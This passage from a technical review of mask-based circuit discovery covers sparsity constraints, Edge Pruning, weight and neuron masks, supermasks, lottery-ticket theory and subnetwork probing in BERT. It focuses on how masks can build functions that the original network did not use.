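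For example, suppose a mechanism consists of two units that achieve little alone. The mismatch with the target is 1 with neither unit, 0.9 with one, and 0 with both. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, the totals are $1$, $0.9 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. The one-unit circuit has the lowest total only if $\lambda$ is both below 0.1 and above 0.9, which is impossible. When $\lambda$ rises above 0.5, the best mask therefore jumps from two units to none.

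### A target sparsity

The alternative is to state the size as a constraint. Let $F$ be the expected mismatch, $d$ the expected share of units kept and $\epsilon$ the largest share allowed. Gallego-Posada and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\text{mask}}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; F + \lambda\,(d - \epsilon).$$

This expression is a Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is now a multiplier that changes during training. The mask's parameters follow gradient descent while the multiplier follows gradient ascent. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - \epsilon$, the amount by which the mask exceeds its limit, so each step is

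$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \epsilon)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a learning rate. The price rises while the mask is too large and falls once it is small enough. Gradient descent on $\lambda$ would do the reverse. It would lower the price whenever the mask was too large, because that reduces the loss, and so remove the penalty just when training needs it.

The multiplier $\lambda$ accumulates past violations of the size limit, so it can stay high after the mask has met the limit and shrink the mask well below it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues avoid this by resetting $\lambda$ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. Their networks reliably reached the requested sizes, but they trained the weights along with the mask, whereas the weights must stay fixed when learning a circuit mask.

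The method of controlling size also affects fabrication. Under a fixed penalty per unit, each unit kept has to reduce the mismatch by enough to offset its penalty. Under a size limit, units add no penalty until the limit is reached. If the real mechanism needs 50 edges and the limit allows 500, the mask can include 450 other edges that each lower the loss only a little. A limit that is too tight may exclude part of the mechanism and leave the mask to make up the difference by other means. Comparing circuits at several sizes is therefore safer than relying on one.

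### The Lagrangian in Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning takes its Lagrangian sparsity term from CoFi, the method introduced in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022). CoFi replaced the plain L0 penalty with this term to control sparsity more precisely. Xia, Zhong and Chen also tried a straight-through estimator, which performed about as well but made the sparsity harder to control.

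In the form that Bhaskar and colleagues use, $s$ is the current sparsity, $t$ is the target, and the loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1\,(t - s) + \lambda_2\,(t - s)^2.$$

Gradient ascent raises $\lambda_1$ in proportion to $t - s$ and $\lambda_2$ in proportion to $(t-s)^2$. So $\lambda_1$ can fall again if the mask becomes sparser than the target, while $\lambda_2$ never falls. The resulting push towards higher sparsity is

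$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial s} = \lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2\,(t - s).$$

With the squared term alone, the push toward the target sparsity weakens as the mask approaches it. If $\lambda_2 = 1$ and the task loss opposes this push with a force of 0.2, sparsity stops 0.1 short of the target. Bhaskar and colleagues prevent this constant lag by including $\lambda_1$, which keeps growing as long as sparsity is below the target.

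The squared term can select circuit sizes that no fixed penalty per unit can. In the two-unit example, adding $0.5\,(k - 1) + 0.5\,(k - 1)^2$ to the mismatch, where $k$ is the number of units kept, gives totals of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 for zero, one and two units. The one-unit circuit now has the lowest total, but it contains only half of the mechanism and has a mismatch of 0.9. A size that a fixed penalty skips may be too small for any complete mechanism.

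In the GPT-2 experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues also raise the target $t$ linearly from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Because runs usually end slightly below $t$, they advise a final value above 1, and they use values up to 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.2 for their largest model. A mask can't remove more than 100% of the edges, so it never reaches a target above 1, and training keeps pushing it to remove more.

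A target above 1 turns the constraint back into a penalty. Once the target $t$ exceeds 1, $t - s$ is always positive, so both multipliers rise until training stops, and the final size depends partly on when it stops. With a final target of 1.1, $t$ passes 1 at about step 2,270, so for the last 730 steps the term pushes towards an empty graph and only the KL loss counteracts it. Even so, runs with the same settings ended at very similar sparsities across 12 random seeds per task, though with partly different edges.

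The schedule can still need tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested small transformers compiled from known programs. For a program that reverses a list, they found it easy to apply too little or too much pressure. They solved this by lengthening training to 6,000 steps and raising the target over the first 5,900.

### Switches for whole components

With switches on edges alone, Edge Pruning tended to stall at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a second set of switches, one for each component's output. An edge from component $j$ to component $i$ is open to the extent of the product

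$$\tilde{z}_{ji} = z_{ji}\, z_j ,$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the edge's own switch and $z_j$ belongs to the component that sends the signal. Closing $z_j$ closes every edge that leaves component $j$. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so one switch does the work of 409.

Xia and colleagues had run into the same problem when compressing models. Removing all 12 heads in a layer is equivalent to removing the layer's attention part, but the switches for the heads rarely all turned off together, so the researchers added a separate switch for the whole attention part.

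The chain rule suggests why this helps. The gradient for a component switch is a sum over its outgoing edges:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i z_{ji}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{z}_{ji}} .$$

Hundreds of weak, noisy signals combine into one estimate of whether the component matters. However, the gradient for an edge's own switch contains the factor $z_j$, so when the component switch reaches 0, its edges' switches get no gradient from the task, even if one of the edges was important.

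The paper is inconsistent about what controls the component switches. Its main text applies the Lagrangian only to edges. An appendix describes a separate term for components as a change made for the largest model, after the term produced higher sparsities in trial runs on a smaller one. But the GPT-2 settings also list target sparsities for components, between 0.68 and 0.72. Checking the code would help anyone reproducing the GPT-2 results.

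### What half-open switches can build

Suppose a component reads two edges carrying signals $u$ and $v$, and removed edges contribute zero. Hard switches allow four inputs: $0$, $u$, $v$ and $u + v$. Fractional switches allow any $\alpha u + \beta v$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the task needs $u + 0.4v$, a fractional mask can supply it, although no choice of whole edges can. With hundreds of incoming edges, the switches act like a small trained layer that mixes the outputs of earlier components in new proportions. Csordás and colleagues made their masks binary to exclude this rescaling.

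Rounding the mask stops it from rescaling signals, but the resulting circuit may not do the task. For example, if two edges each carry the signal $a$ and the target is also $a$, the masked network outputs $(m_1 + m_2)\,a$, so every mask with $m_1 + m_2 = 1$ fits exactly. One such mask has both values at 0.5, and rounding them in the same direction gives either 0 or $2a$, both of which are wrong. The masks $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ fit just as well and rounding doesn't change them, but nothing in the task favors one over the other.

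The L0 penalty pushes the mask toward keeping one edge and removing the other, because the penalty is higher for two half-open switches than for one open and one closed. An L1 penalty would be the same for all of these masks. Hard random switches also push the mask toward one edge. If each edge is kept with probability 0.5, half of the draws deliver 0 or $2a$ instead of $a$, which raises the loss. The random draws then determine which edge the researcher reports as the circuit.

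Even the masks that survive rounding may misdescribe the network. In the full network both edges are open, and together they contribute $2a$. If the target $a$ is the full network's own value, some third edge must subtract $a$, and all of these masks leave that edge out.

### Choosing the threshold

Csordás and colleagues round the mask at a fixed keep probability of 0.5. The exact threshold seldom matters because most of their probabilities end up near 0 or 1. In preliminary runs on SCAN, a dataset of written commands, however, thresholding deleted the entire input layer. The network's large word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) gave it many interchangeable sets of weights for reading the input, so each weight ended with a low keep probability. The researchers solved the problem by shrinking the embeddings to 16 dimensions.

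This can happen even though every switch was exactly 0 or 1 during training. Suppose any one of ten weights is enough, and each is kept with probability 0.3. At least one is present in 97% of random masks, so the loss stays low, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten.

Bhaskar and colleagues search for the threshold instead. They use the average of all the switch values as the share to keep, then find the threshold that keeps this share with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Unlike with a fixed threshold, researchers can use the same search to reach any exact sparsity they want.

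Matching the average preserves the number of open edges but not the signal on each one. An edge that passed a quarter of its signal during training enters the circuit at full strength if the threshold is 0.2, and one that passed three quarters is removed if the threshold is 0.8. A single threshold for the whole graph would round both edges in the half-open pair the same way unless it fell between their mask values. Xia and colleagues set a separate threshold for each weight matrix, based on its expected sparsity.

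The safest check is to measure faithfulness again after rounding. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis et al., 2025) does this with a modified version of Edge Pruning on a small transformer trained to continue interleaved number sequences. Each sequence resumes after a label that identifies it. On the first value after the label, the full model, which has 32,936 edges, had a squared error of 0.002, and a rounded circuit of 200 edges had an error of 0.01. On the second value, the full model's error was 0.004 and that of a rounded 40-edge circuit was 0.02. Both circuits still worked after rounding, but with about five times the full model's error.

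Daniels and colleagues also warn that their threshold search does not require the surviving edges to form a viable path from the start of the residual stream to its end. The search uses only each switch's value, so it can keep a component's outgoing edge while dropping all of its incoming edges. The outgoing edge then carries no information about the prompt.

The effect of keeping an edge that is disconnected from the input depends on the replacement value. If removed edges carry activations from a corrupted example, a component with no incoming edges left produces exactly its corrupted output, so keeping its outgoing edges adds to the edge count without changing the result. If removed edges contribute zero, the component may still produce a constant vector, which can push the output towards the right answer on every prompt. A researcher can find these edges by tracing the circuit from the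 input and flagging any edge the trace does not reach.

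## What can a mask over individual weights find or build?

A single weight is the smallest unit a mask can control, and the mask removes it by setting it to zero. GPT-2 Small has several thousand times as many weights as edges. A weight mask can therefore separate functions that a coarser mask can't, but it also has far more ways to build a function that the network never had.

### Shared neurons, separate weights

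Two functions can run through the same neurons and still share no computation. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, which only carry signals, while the weights between them perform the computation. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 neurons each, with 10,000 weights between them. If each of two functions uses every neuron but has its own 3,000 weights, their neuron masks are identical, and only weight masks show that the functions don't overlap.

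Their example is the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and uses gates to control what it remembers. One set of weights connects the current input to a gate, and another connects the network's memory to the same gate. A neuron mask has to keep or remove both sets together.

To test whether trained networks separate functions in this way, they train a network on a whole problem, freeze it, and train a mask on one part of the problem. They then train a second mask on another part and compare the two masks.

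### Addition and multiplication in one network

In the first experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested an LSTM and a feedforward network, in which signals pass once through a series of layers. Each network had to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform.

Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between. Because the masks differ so much in size, even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would make up only 26% of the weights used by at least one task. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, and they trust accuracy more than overlap.

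The second experiment tested whether a network reuses one mechanism for two identical tasks. The networks received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, again keeping the last two digits, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could compute both sums, but the masks for the two sums shared few weights.

The table gives accuracies in percent for both experiments, where guessing would score about 1%. An inverted mask leaves only the complement.

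| Network | Mask trained on | Same task | Other task | Same task, inverted mask | Other task, inverted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feedforward | $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | $c+d$ | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
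| LSTM | $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | $c+d$ | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 |

Removing addition's weights cut multiplication accuracy to 69% in the feedforward network and 6% in the LSTM, so the two operations use only partly separate weights. With the addition mask in place, the feedforward network mostly added even when the input specified multiplication. This would be expected from a mask trained only on additions, where the weights that select the operation don't improve accuracy but still incur the penalty, so the resulting addition circuit leaves them out.

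The masks separate the two sums much more cleanly. Some of this separation is automatic, since each sum depends on its own input and output weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, applying the inverted mask only to the hidden layers and using a mask trained on the full problem for the input and output layers. Removing the hidden weights for $a+b$ then left the LSTM at 16% on that sum and 97% on the other. For the feedforward network, the figures were 7% and 62%. They also checked that the method can detect sharing. When they copied one sum's input and output weights over the other's, making the sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers, the two masks overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

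When the researchers removed only the hidden weights for one sum and left the input and output layers unmasked, the network still got about 90% on both sums. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition, but they leave the cause open. The mask search probably didn't create this backup, because the inverted mask was never trained to perform the sum whose weights it removes. Backups also weaken the conclusion that the network learned addition twice. If several subnetworks can perform a sum, two masks may differ partly because each search found a different one.

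### Masks trained on part of the data

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks learn general rules. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. The researchers trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets, such as one in which "jump" appears only on its own. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from the restricted set. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. They concluded that the networks use separate weights for particular combinations instead of one reusable rule. Masks trained on easy mathematics questions and tested on hard ones gave a similar result.

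This conclusion depends on the mask keeping a general rule whenever the network has one. The size penalty may work against that, because a smaller subnetwork that handles only the restricted commands would score better than a larger one that handles them all.

Their image experiments have a related weakness. They trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and kept the output layer's mask fixed. Accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a 110-layer network, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. They infer that each class relies on its own weights. However, when the training data contain no airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing weights that make this answer likely also lowers the loss. Part of the drop may therefore come from the mask suppressing the class.

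### New tasks for a frozen network

Engineers have also used weight masks to deliberately give networks new abilities. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) wanted to add tasks to an image classifier without harming its performance on old ones. They froze VGG-16, a network trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, and trained a separate mask for each new task. Each mask initially kept the whole network. They used a deterministic step function with a straight-through gradient and trained on the task loss alone, with no size penalty. They also trained a new final layer for each task because the new tasks had different classes.

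The table compares this with training only the new final layer and with fine-tuning a separate copy of the whole network. The first three numeric columns are error rates.

| New task | Final layer only | Mask and final layer | Fine-tuning | Weights removed by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| Car models | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Flower species | 20.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
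| Painters | 49.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 27.2% |

All three methods use a new final layer, so the improvement from the first column to the second comes from the mask. On cars, removing 17% of the weights cut the error rate from 54.7% to 11.9%. The features that reach the final layer in the unmasked network distinguish car models poorly, and zeroing some weights made them distinguish car models well. In deeper networks, masks did somewhat worse than fine-tuning. With ResNet-50, the error rate on painters was 28.7% for the mask and 24.4% for fine-tuning.

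Many of the features the masks used were already in the network. For birds and flowers, the masks left the early layers almost unchanged and removed more weights in later ones. Piggyback therefore shows that masks can build a new computation, a classifier the network did not have, by recombining existing features.

Mallya and colleagues then tried the same procedure on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The masked network classified birds into 200 species with 34% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Its final layer was trained, so it is hard to know how much of this accuracy is due to the mask.

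### Masks over untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained only the mask. They were studying the lottery ticket procedure, in which researchers train a network, remove the weights that end up small, reset the others to their initial random values and train again. The smaller network often learns as well as the original. Zhou and colleagues found evidence that the removed weights had mostly been moving towards zero during training. Setting them to zero moves them in the same direction, so masking is in this sense a kind of training.

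They applied such masks to networks whose weights were still at their random initial values. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits where guessing scores 10%, keeping only the weights that became large when the network was trained gave almost 40% accuracy. Keeping only those that also had the same sign after training raised this to about 80%. They call these masks supermasks.

Zhou and colleagues then trained supermasks directly, learning a keep probability for each weight. A small network reached 95.3% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% with trained weights. A network with six convolutional layers reached 65.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% with trained weights. Removing weights weakens the signal in each layer. When they scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, accuracy rose to 97.8% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, close to ordinary training.

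Ramanujan and colleagues, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They suspected that random masks were holding the method back, because a large network would almost never run with the same mask twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and keeps the top $k$ percent in each layer. (An "edge" in this name is a single weight.) For the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the score changes by

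$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,w_{uv} Z_u ,$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The product $w_{uv}Z_u$ is what the weight would add to $v$'s input. If adding it would lower the loss, the score goes up, even when the weight is currently outside the subnetwork. A removed weight can therefore return.

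In a Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with random weights, edge-popup found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights scores the same, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scores 78.1%. The frozen random weights had the same magnitude within each layer and differed only in sign. When they were drawn from a normal distribution instead, accuracy fell to 68.0%.

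The best masks on CIFAR-10 kept 30 to 70% of the weights. Accuracy was worst near 0%, where almost no weights are left, and near 100%, where the network is almost the same as the original random one. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by noting that the number of possible subnetworks is greatest when the mask keeps half of the weights. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also improved accuracy. Both findings suggest that the ability comes from having many subnetworks to choose from, which is a problem for weight masks on large models because they have far more subnetworks.

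Randomly weighted transformers can also contain working subnetworks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied several different masks to a single layer of random weights, so that each masked copy served as a different layer. The result scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on a German–English translation benchmark. With frozen word embeddings from a trained model, it scored 34.14, which was 98% of a small trained transformer's score. On a larger benchmark, it reached 92% of a bigger trained model's score. The trained embeddings contributed to these last two results, but the rest of the network was random.

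### Why a random network contains so many functions

The strong lottery ticket theorem explains why such subnetworks exist. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, consider a target network $F$ with $d$ inputs, $l$ layers and $n$ neurons per layer. Its neurons are rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Each of its weights is at most $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ in size, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and no layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The second network, $G$, has $2l$ layers and random weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. If $G$ is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a weight mask $m$ for which

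$$\sup_{\|x\|\le 1}\,\big|G_m(x) - F(x)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

Some mask makes the random network agree with the target to within $\epsilon$ on every input of length at most 1. The required width grows polynomially with $d$, $n$, $l$ and $1/\epsilon$, and with $\log(1/\delta)$. The masked network needs only a constant times as many weights as $F$.

The proof uses two random layers to imitate each layer of the target. Write $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$. Multiplying an input $x$ by a target weight $w$ is the same as computing

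$$w x = \mathrm{relu}(w x) - \mathrm{relu}(-w x).$$

A hidden neuron with incoming weight $W$ and outgoing weight $u$ contributes $u\,\mathrm{relu}(W x)$. The mask keeps one neuron with positive $u$ for which $|u|W$ is close to $w$, and one with negative $u$ for which $|u|W$ is close to $-w$. It cuts the connections from $x$ to all the other neurons. Suitable neurons are rare, but a layer much wider than $d/\epsilon$ will very probably contain them for every input.

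Waiting for a single good match is wasteful because several frozen weights can add up to the target instead. Suppose a positive signal can reach a neuron by four parallel paths, which multiply it by 0.31, −0.62, 0.88 and 0.24. The target weight is 0.55. The closest single path is 0.31, which misses by 0.24. Keeping the first and last paths gives exactly

$$0.31 + 0.24 = 0.55 .$$

For a target of 0.26, the mask would instead keep −0.62 and 0.88. Four paths give 16 possible sums, and each additional path doubles that number.

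Choosing numbers from a set so that they add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem. With 15 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 16 of the 32,768 subsets, on average, have sums within 0.001 of 0.55. Finding a single weight that close would take about 1,000 draws. Each added weight doubles the number of subsets, so the number of weights needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the required precision. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) applies this idea to the theorem and is subtitled "Logarithmic Over-Parameterization is Sufficient".

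For circuit research, the 16 solutions matter as much as the small number of weights. A mask can build the same function in many ways, even from frozen weights that had no role in it before masking.

The theorem proves only that a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best weight mask for every possible dataset, although gradient descent often finds a good one in the supermask experiments. The proof covers random feedforward networks, so it doesn't directly apply to trained networks or to attention. The result also depends on masking individual weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole neurons is only as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training the output weights, which is too weak to imitate even one rectified linear unit efficiently.

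### Is a trained network safer to mask?

Csordás and colleagues respond to the supermask results. They argue that a random network contains many subnetworks that might be useful for any task, whereas training tunes a network's subnetworks to the task it learns and so probably leaves fewer that do something radically different. They also train each mask on part of the network's own training data. The network already performs that subtask well, so the mask can get the best score by selecting the existing mechanism. They add that supermasks did worse on harder problems, and that some of their own problems are considerably harder than digit recognition. A check that masked only half of the layers mostly supported their arguments.

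The argument about training data seems the strongest. When the full network gets 100% on addition, a mask can gain little accuracy by building a new mechanism. But training may still produce a mask that keeps a different subnetwork, if that subnetwork is equally accurate and smaller. If the real mechanism uses 5,000 weights and some accidental combination can do the same sums with 3,000, the size penalty favours the accidental one.

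Piggyback's results count against the claim that training leaves less room for new functions. With ResNet-50, masks over ImageNet-trained weights had an error rate of 18.4% when classifying birds, compared with 66.2% for masks over random weights, so training made the weights much more useful for a new task. But the new tasks were all image classification, so training could still leave less room for functions unrelated to the original task.

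The argument from difficulty is also weak, because edge-popup had already matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet in 2019. Csordás and colleagues' position is reasonable when the full network already does the task and the mask is trained on data from the network's own training set. Even then, their argument makes fabrication less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### A mask trained where the network fails

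Kumon and Yanaka (2025) drop one of these safeguards in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They ask whether a transformer that fails on new sentence structures still contains a subnetwork that can handle them. They trained small transformers from scratch either to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In the 80,000 training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

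They then froze each network and trained a hard concrete mask over its weights, using sentences with the new structures and their correct answers. They tested the mask on other sentences of the same kind. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and an output counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

| Task | New position of the phrase | Full network | Masked network |
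|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The masks kept around 50 to 70% of the weights in most layers, and the masked networks still scored at least 94% on familiar structures. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained network implements an algorithm for the new structures.

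To see what the subnetworks relied on, they erased grammatical information from the activations, layer by layer, so that no linear classifier could recover it. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy on that structure much less than they expected if the network applied the grammatical rule. They infer that the subnetwork also uses a method that does not follow the rule. In translation, this method appeared early in training, while the part that depends on grammar developed gradually.

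It is hard to tell whether these subnetworks existed before the masks were trained. The full network translates none of the sentences with modified subjects correctly, so it has no successful behaviour on them for the masks to reproduce, and training on the correct translations favours any combination of weights that produces them. Kumon and Yanaka rely on earlier evidence from Cao and colleagues that such masks learn little by themselves, but that evidence comes from other networks and tasks. Masking an untrained network in the same way would show how much the mask can learn here.

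The network may instead contain a working mechanism that another mechanism overrides, and the mask could reveal it by removing the competing one. One of their results fits this explanation. In the subnetworks for modified subjects, erasing information about phrases that modify direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for logical formulas. A pattern learned from direct objects seems to have been interfering with the right answer. But this shows interference within the masked network, so the mask could still have built the mechanism that was being blocked.

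## What changes when the mask covers neurons, attention heads or blocks?

Masking larger units leaves fewer possible circuits. The attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small contain about 85 million weights but only 144 heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible head masks and roughly $2^{85{,}000{,}000}$ possible weight masks. Learning a head mask therefore leaves far less room to build a computation the model did not already have. But each mask entry keeps or removes many weights at once, even if the task needs only some of them.

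### What each switch removes

An MLP turns its input $x$ into a list of hidden values $h$, then writes a weighted sum of vectors to the residual stream. Leaving out the biases,

$$h = g(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad y = \sum_k h_k\,w_k ,$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function and $w_k$ is column $k$ of the output matrix. An attention head in GPT-2 Small copies 64 numbers, called channels, from other token positions and computes from them the vector that it writes to the stream. A block is all of a layer's attention or its whole MLP. The table shows what disappears when the replacement value is zero.

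| Unit | Number in GPT-2 Small | What a closed switch removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden MLP neuron | 36,864 | One term $h_k w_k$ of the MLP's output |
| MLP output coordinate | 9,216 | One entry of $y$, with every hidden neuron's share in it |
| Attention channel | 9,216 | One of the 64 numbers that a head copies |
| Attention head | 144 | The whole vector that the head writes |
| Attention or MLP block | 24 | Everything that part of the layer writes |

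Researchers use "neuron" for both hidden MLP neurons and MLP output coordinates. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, lets the user choose between them. Its default setting, `mlp_out`, scores the MLP's output to the residual stream, so a "neuron" is one of the stream's coordinates. The `post_act` setting scores the hidden values after the nonlinearity. Seth and colleagues note that most interpretability work uses "MLP neurons" to mean these hidden units. They chose `mlp_out` as the default because it takes less compute and treats attention and MLPs alike.

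Masking hidden neurons and masking the MLP's output coordinates can give quite different results. Suppose two hidden neurons have values 2 and 1 and write along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so the MLP's output is $(3, 1)$. Removing the first hidden neuron leaves $(1, -1)$, but removing the first output coordinate leaves $(0, 1)$. Output coordinates are also harder to interpret because, apart from the effects of normalisation, one could rotate the residual stream's coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the function the model computes. A report that a circuit contains 200 neurons therefore means little unless we know which of the two was masked.

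### Subnetwork probing in BERT

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the masked unit in one study of probing. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to test whether the model encodes some property. A powerful classifier can learn the task itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model encodes the property. Cao and colleagues proposed masking the model instead, since choosing which parts to keep should teach it less than training new weights would.

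They used BERT, a 2018 language model from Google with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and three tasks:

- Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on.
- Dependency parsing finds which word each word depends on grammatically, and how.
- Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations.

For each task, they froze BERT, trained hard concrete switches that set weights to zero, and trained a readout that turns the masked model's output into an answer. They compared this with MLP-1, a probe that places a one-hidden-layer network between the unmasked BERT and the same kind of readout.

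One paper describes BERT's encoder as 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights. A mask could have one switch for each matrix, group of columns, single column (the paper's definition of a neuron), part of a column or single weight. Under this description, masking whole matrices takes 72 switches, masking neurons takes 55,296 and masking individual weights takes over 42 million.

To compare the probes, they counted the bits needed to write down each one: one per switch for a mask, and between 1 and 32 per parameter for MLP-1. The mask was more accurate at any number of bits. For tagging and parsing, 72 bits were enough for high accuracy, whereas MLP-1's accuracy fell badly at around 20,000 bits. However, the count leaves out the trained readout, which has about 13,000 real-valued weights for tagging with the 17 universal part-of-speech labels. Both probes have a readout, so the comparison between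 them is fair, but much more than 72 bits were learned in training.

The next table gives scores for neuron masks, as percentages. "Encoder reset" means Cao and colleagues replaced the encoder's weights with random ones but kept the trained word embeddings. "All reset" means they randomised the embeddings too.

| Task | State of BERT | Neuron mask | MLP-1 | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
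| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | All reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | All reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entity recognition | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | All reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better than MLP-1 at finding what a trained model has learned and worse at learning a task on its own. The scores on pretrained BERT support the first claim on all three tasks. The second claim has its clearest support in entity recognition with everything reset, where the mask scored 30.83 and MLP-1 scored 53.25. In parsing with the encoder reset, the two probes were almost level. The second claim fails for part-of-speech tagging, where the mask scored higher than MLP-1 on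 both random models (87.53 against 86.53 with the encoder reset).

The results better support the weaker claim that the gap between the pretrained model and either random model was larger for the mask than for MLP-1 on every task. The high tagging scores with a random encoder are also unsurprising, because the model kept its embeddings and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

Raising the size penalty made the mask less able to learn entity recognition from a random model, but it also lowered the score on the trained one. With a maximum $\lambda$ of 25 instead of 1, the score with everything reset fell from 30.83 to 3.41, and the pretrained score fell from 87.94 to 72.26.

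The location of the kept weights is further evidence that the masks found existing structure. In pretrained BERT, each task's subnetwork was concentrated in particular layers, with tagging lowest, then parsing, then entity recognition. Earlier work that trained a classifier on each layer had found the same order. In the model with a random encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly across layers. A mask that builds a function from random parts is unlikely to favor one layer, so the concentration in pretrained BERT suggests that training had already put structure in those layers.

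Cao and colleagues compared masks with different unit sizes only on the pretrained model, so their results don't show how much more a weight mask could learn than a neuron mask on a random BERT.

### Masks over attention heads

In 2019, Voita and colleagues put hard concrete switches on the attention heads of a translation model. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, lowered its English–Russian translation score by only 0.15 BLEU. The same year, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by a gradient-based score instead of training a mask. They found that a trained model could do without many of its heads and some layers could work with only one.

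Both groups asked how many heads a model needs for its full task. Voita and colleagues also kept training the weights while removing heads, so the remaining heads could learn to compensate. Circuit researchers now usually freeze the weights and learn a mask for one narrow behaviour, and they often replace a removed head's activation with its activation on another input. Many also mask components smaller than a head.

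### Node masks in weight-sparse transformers

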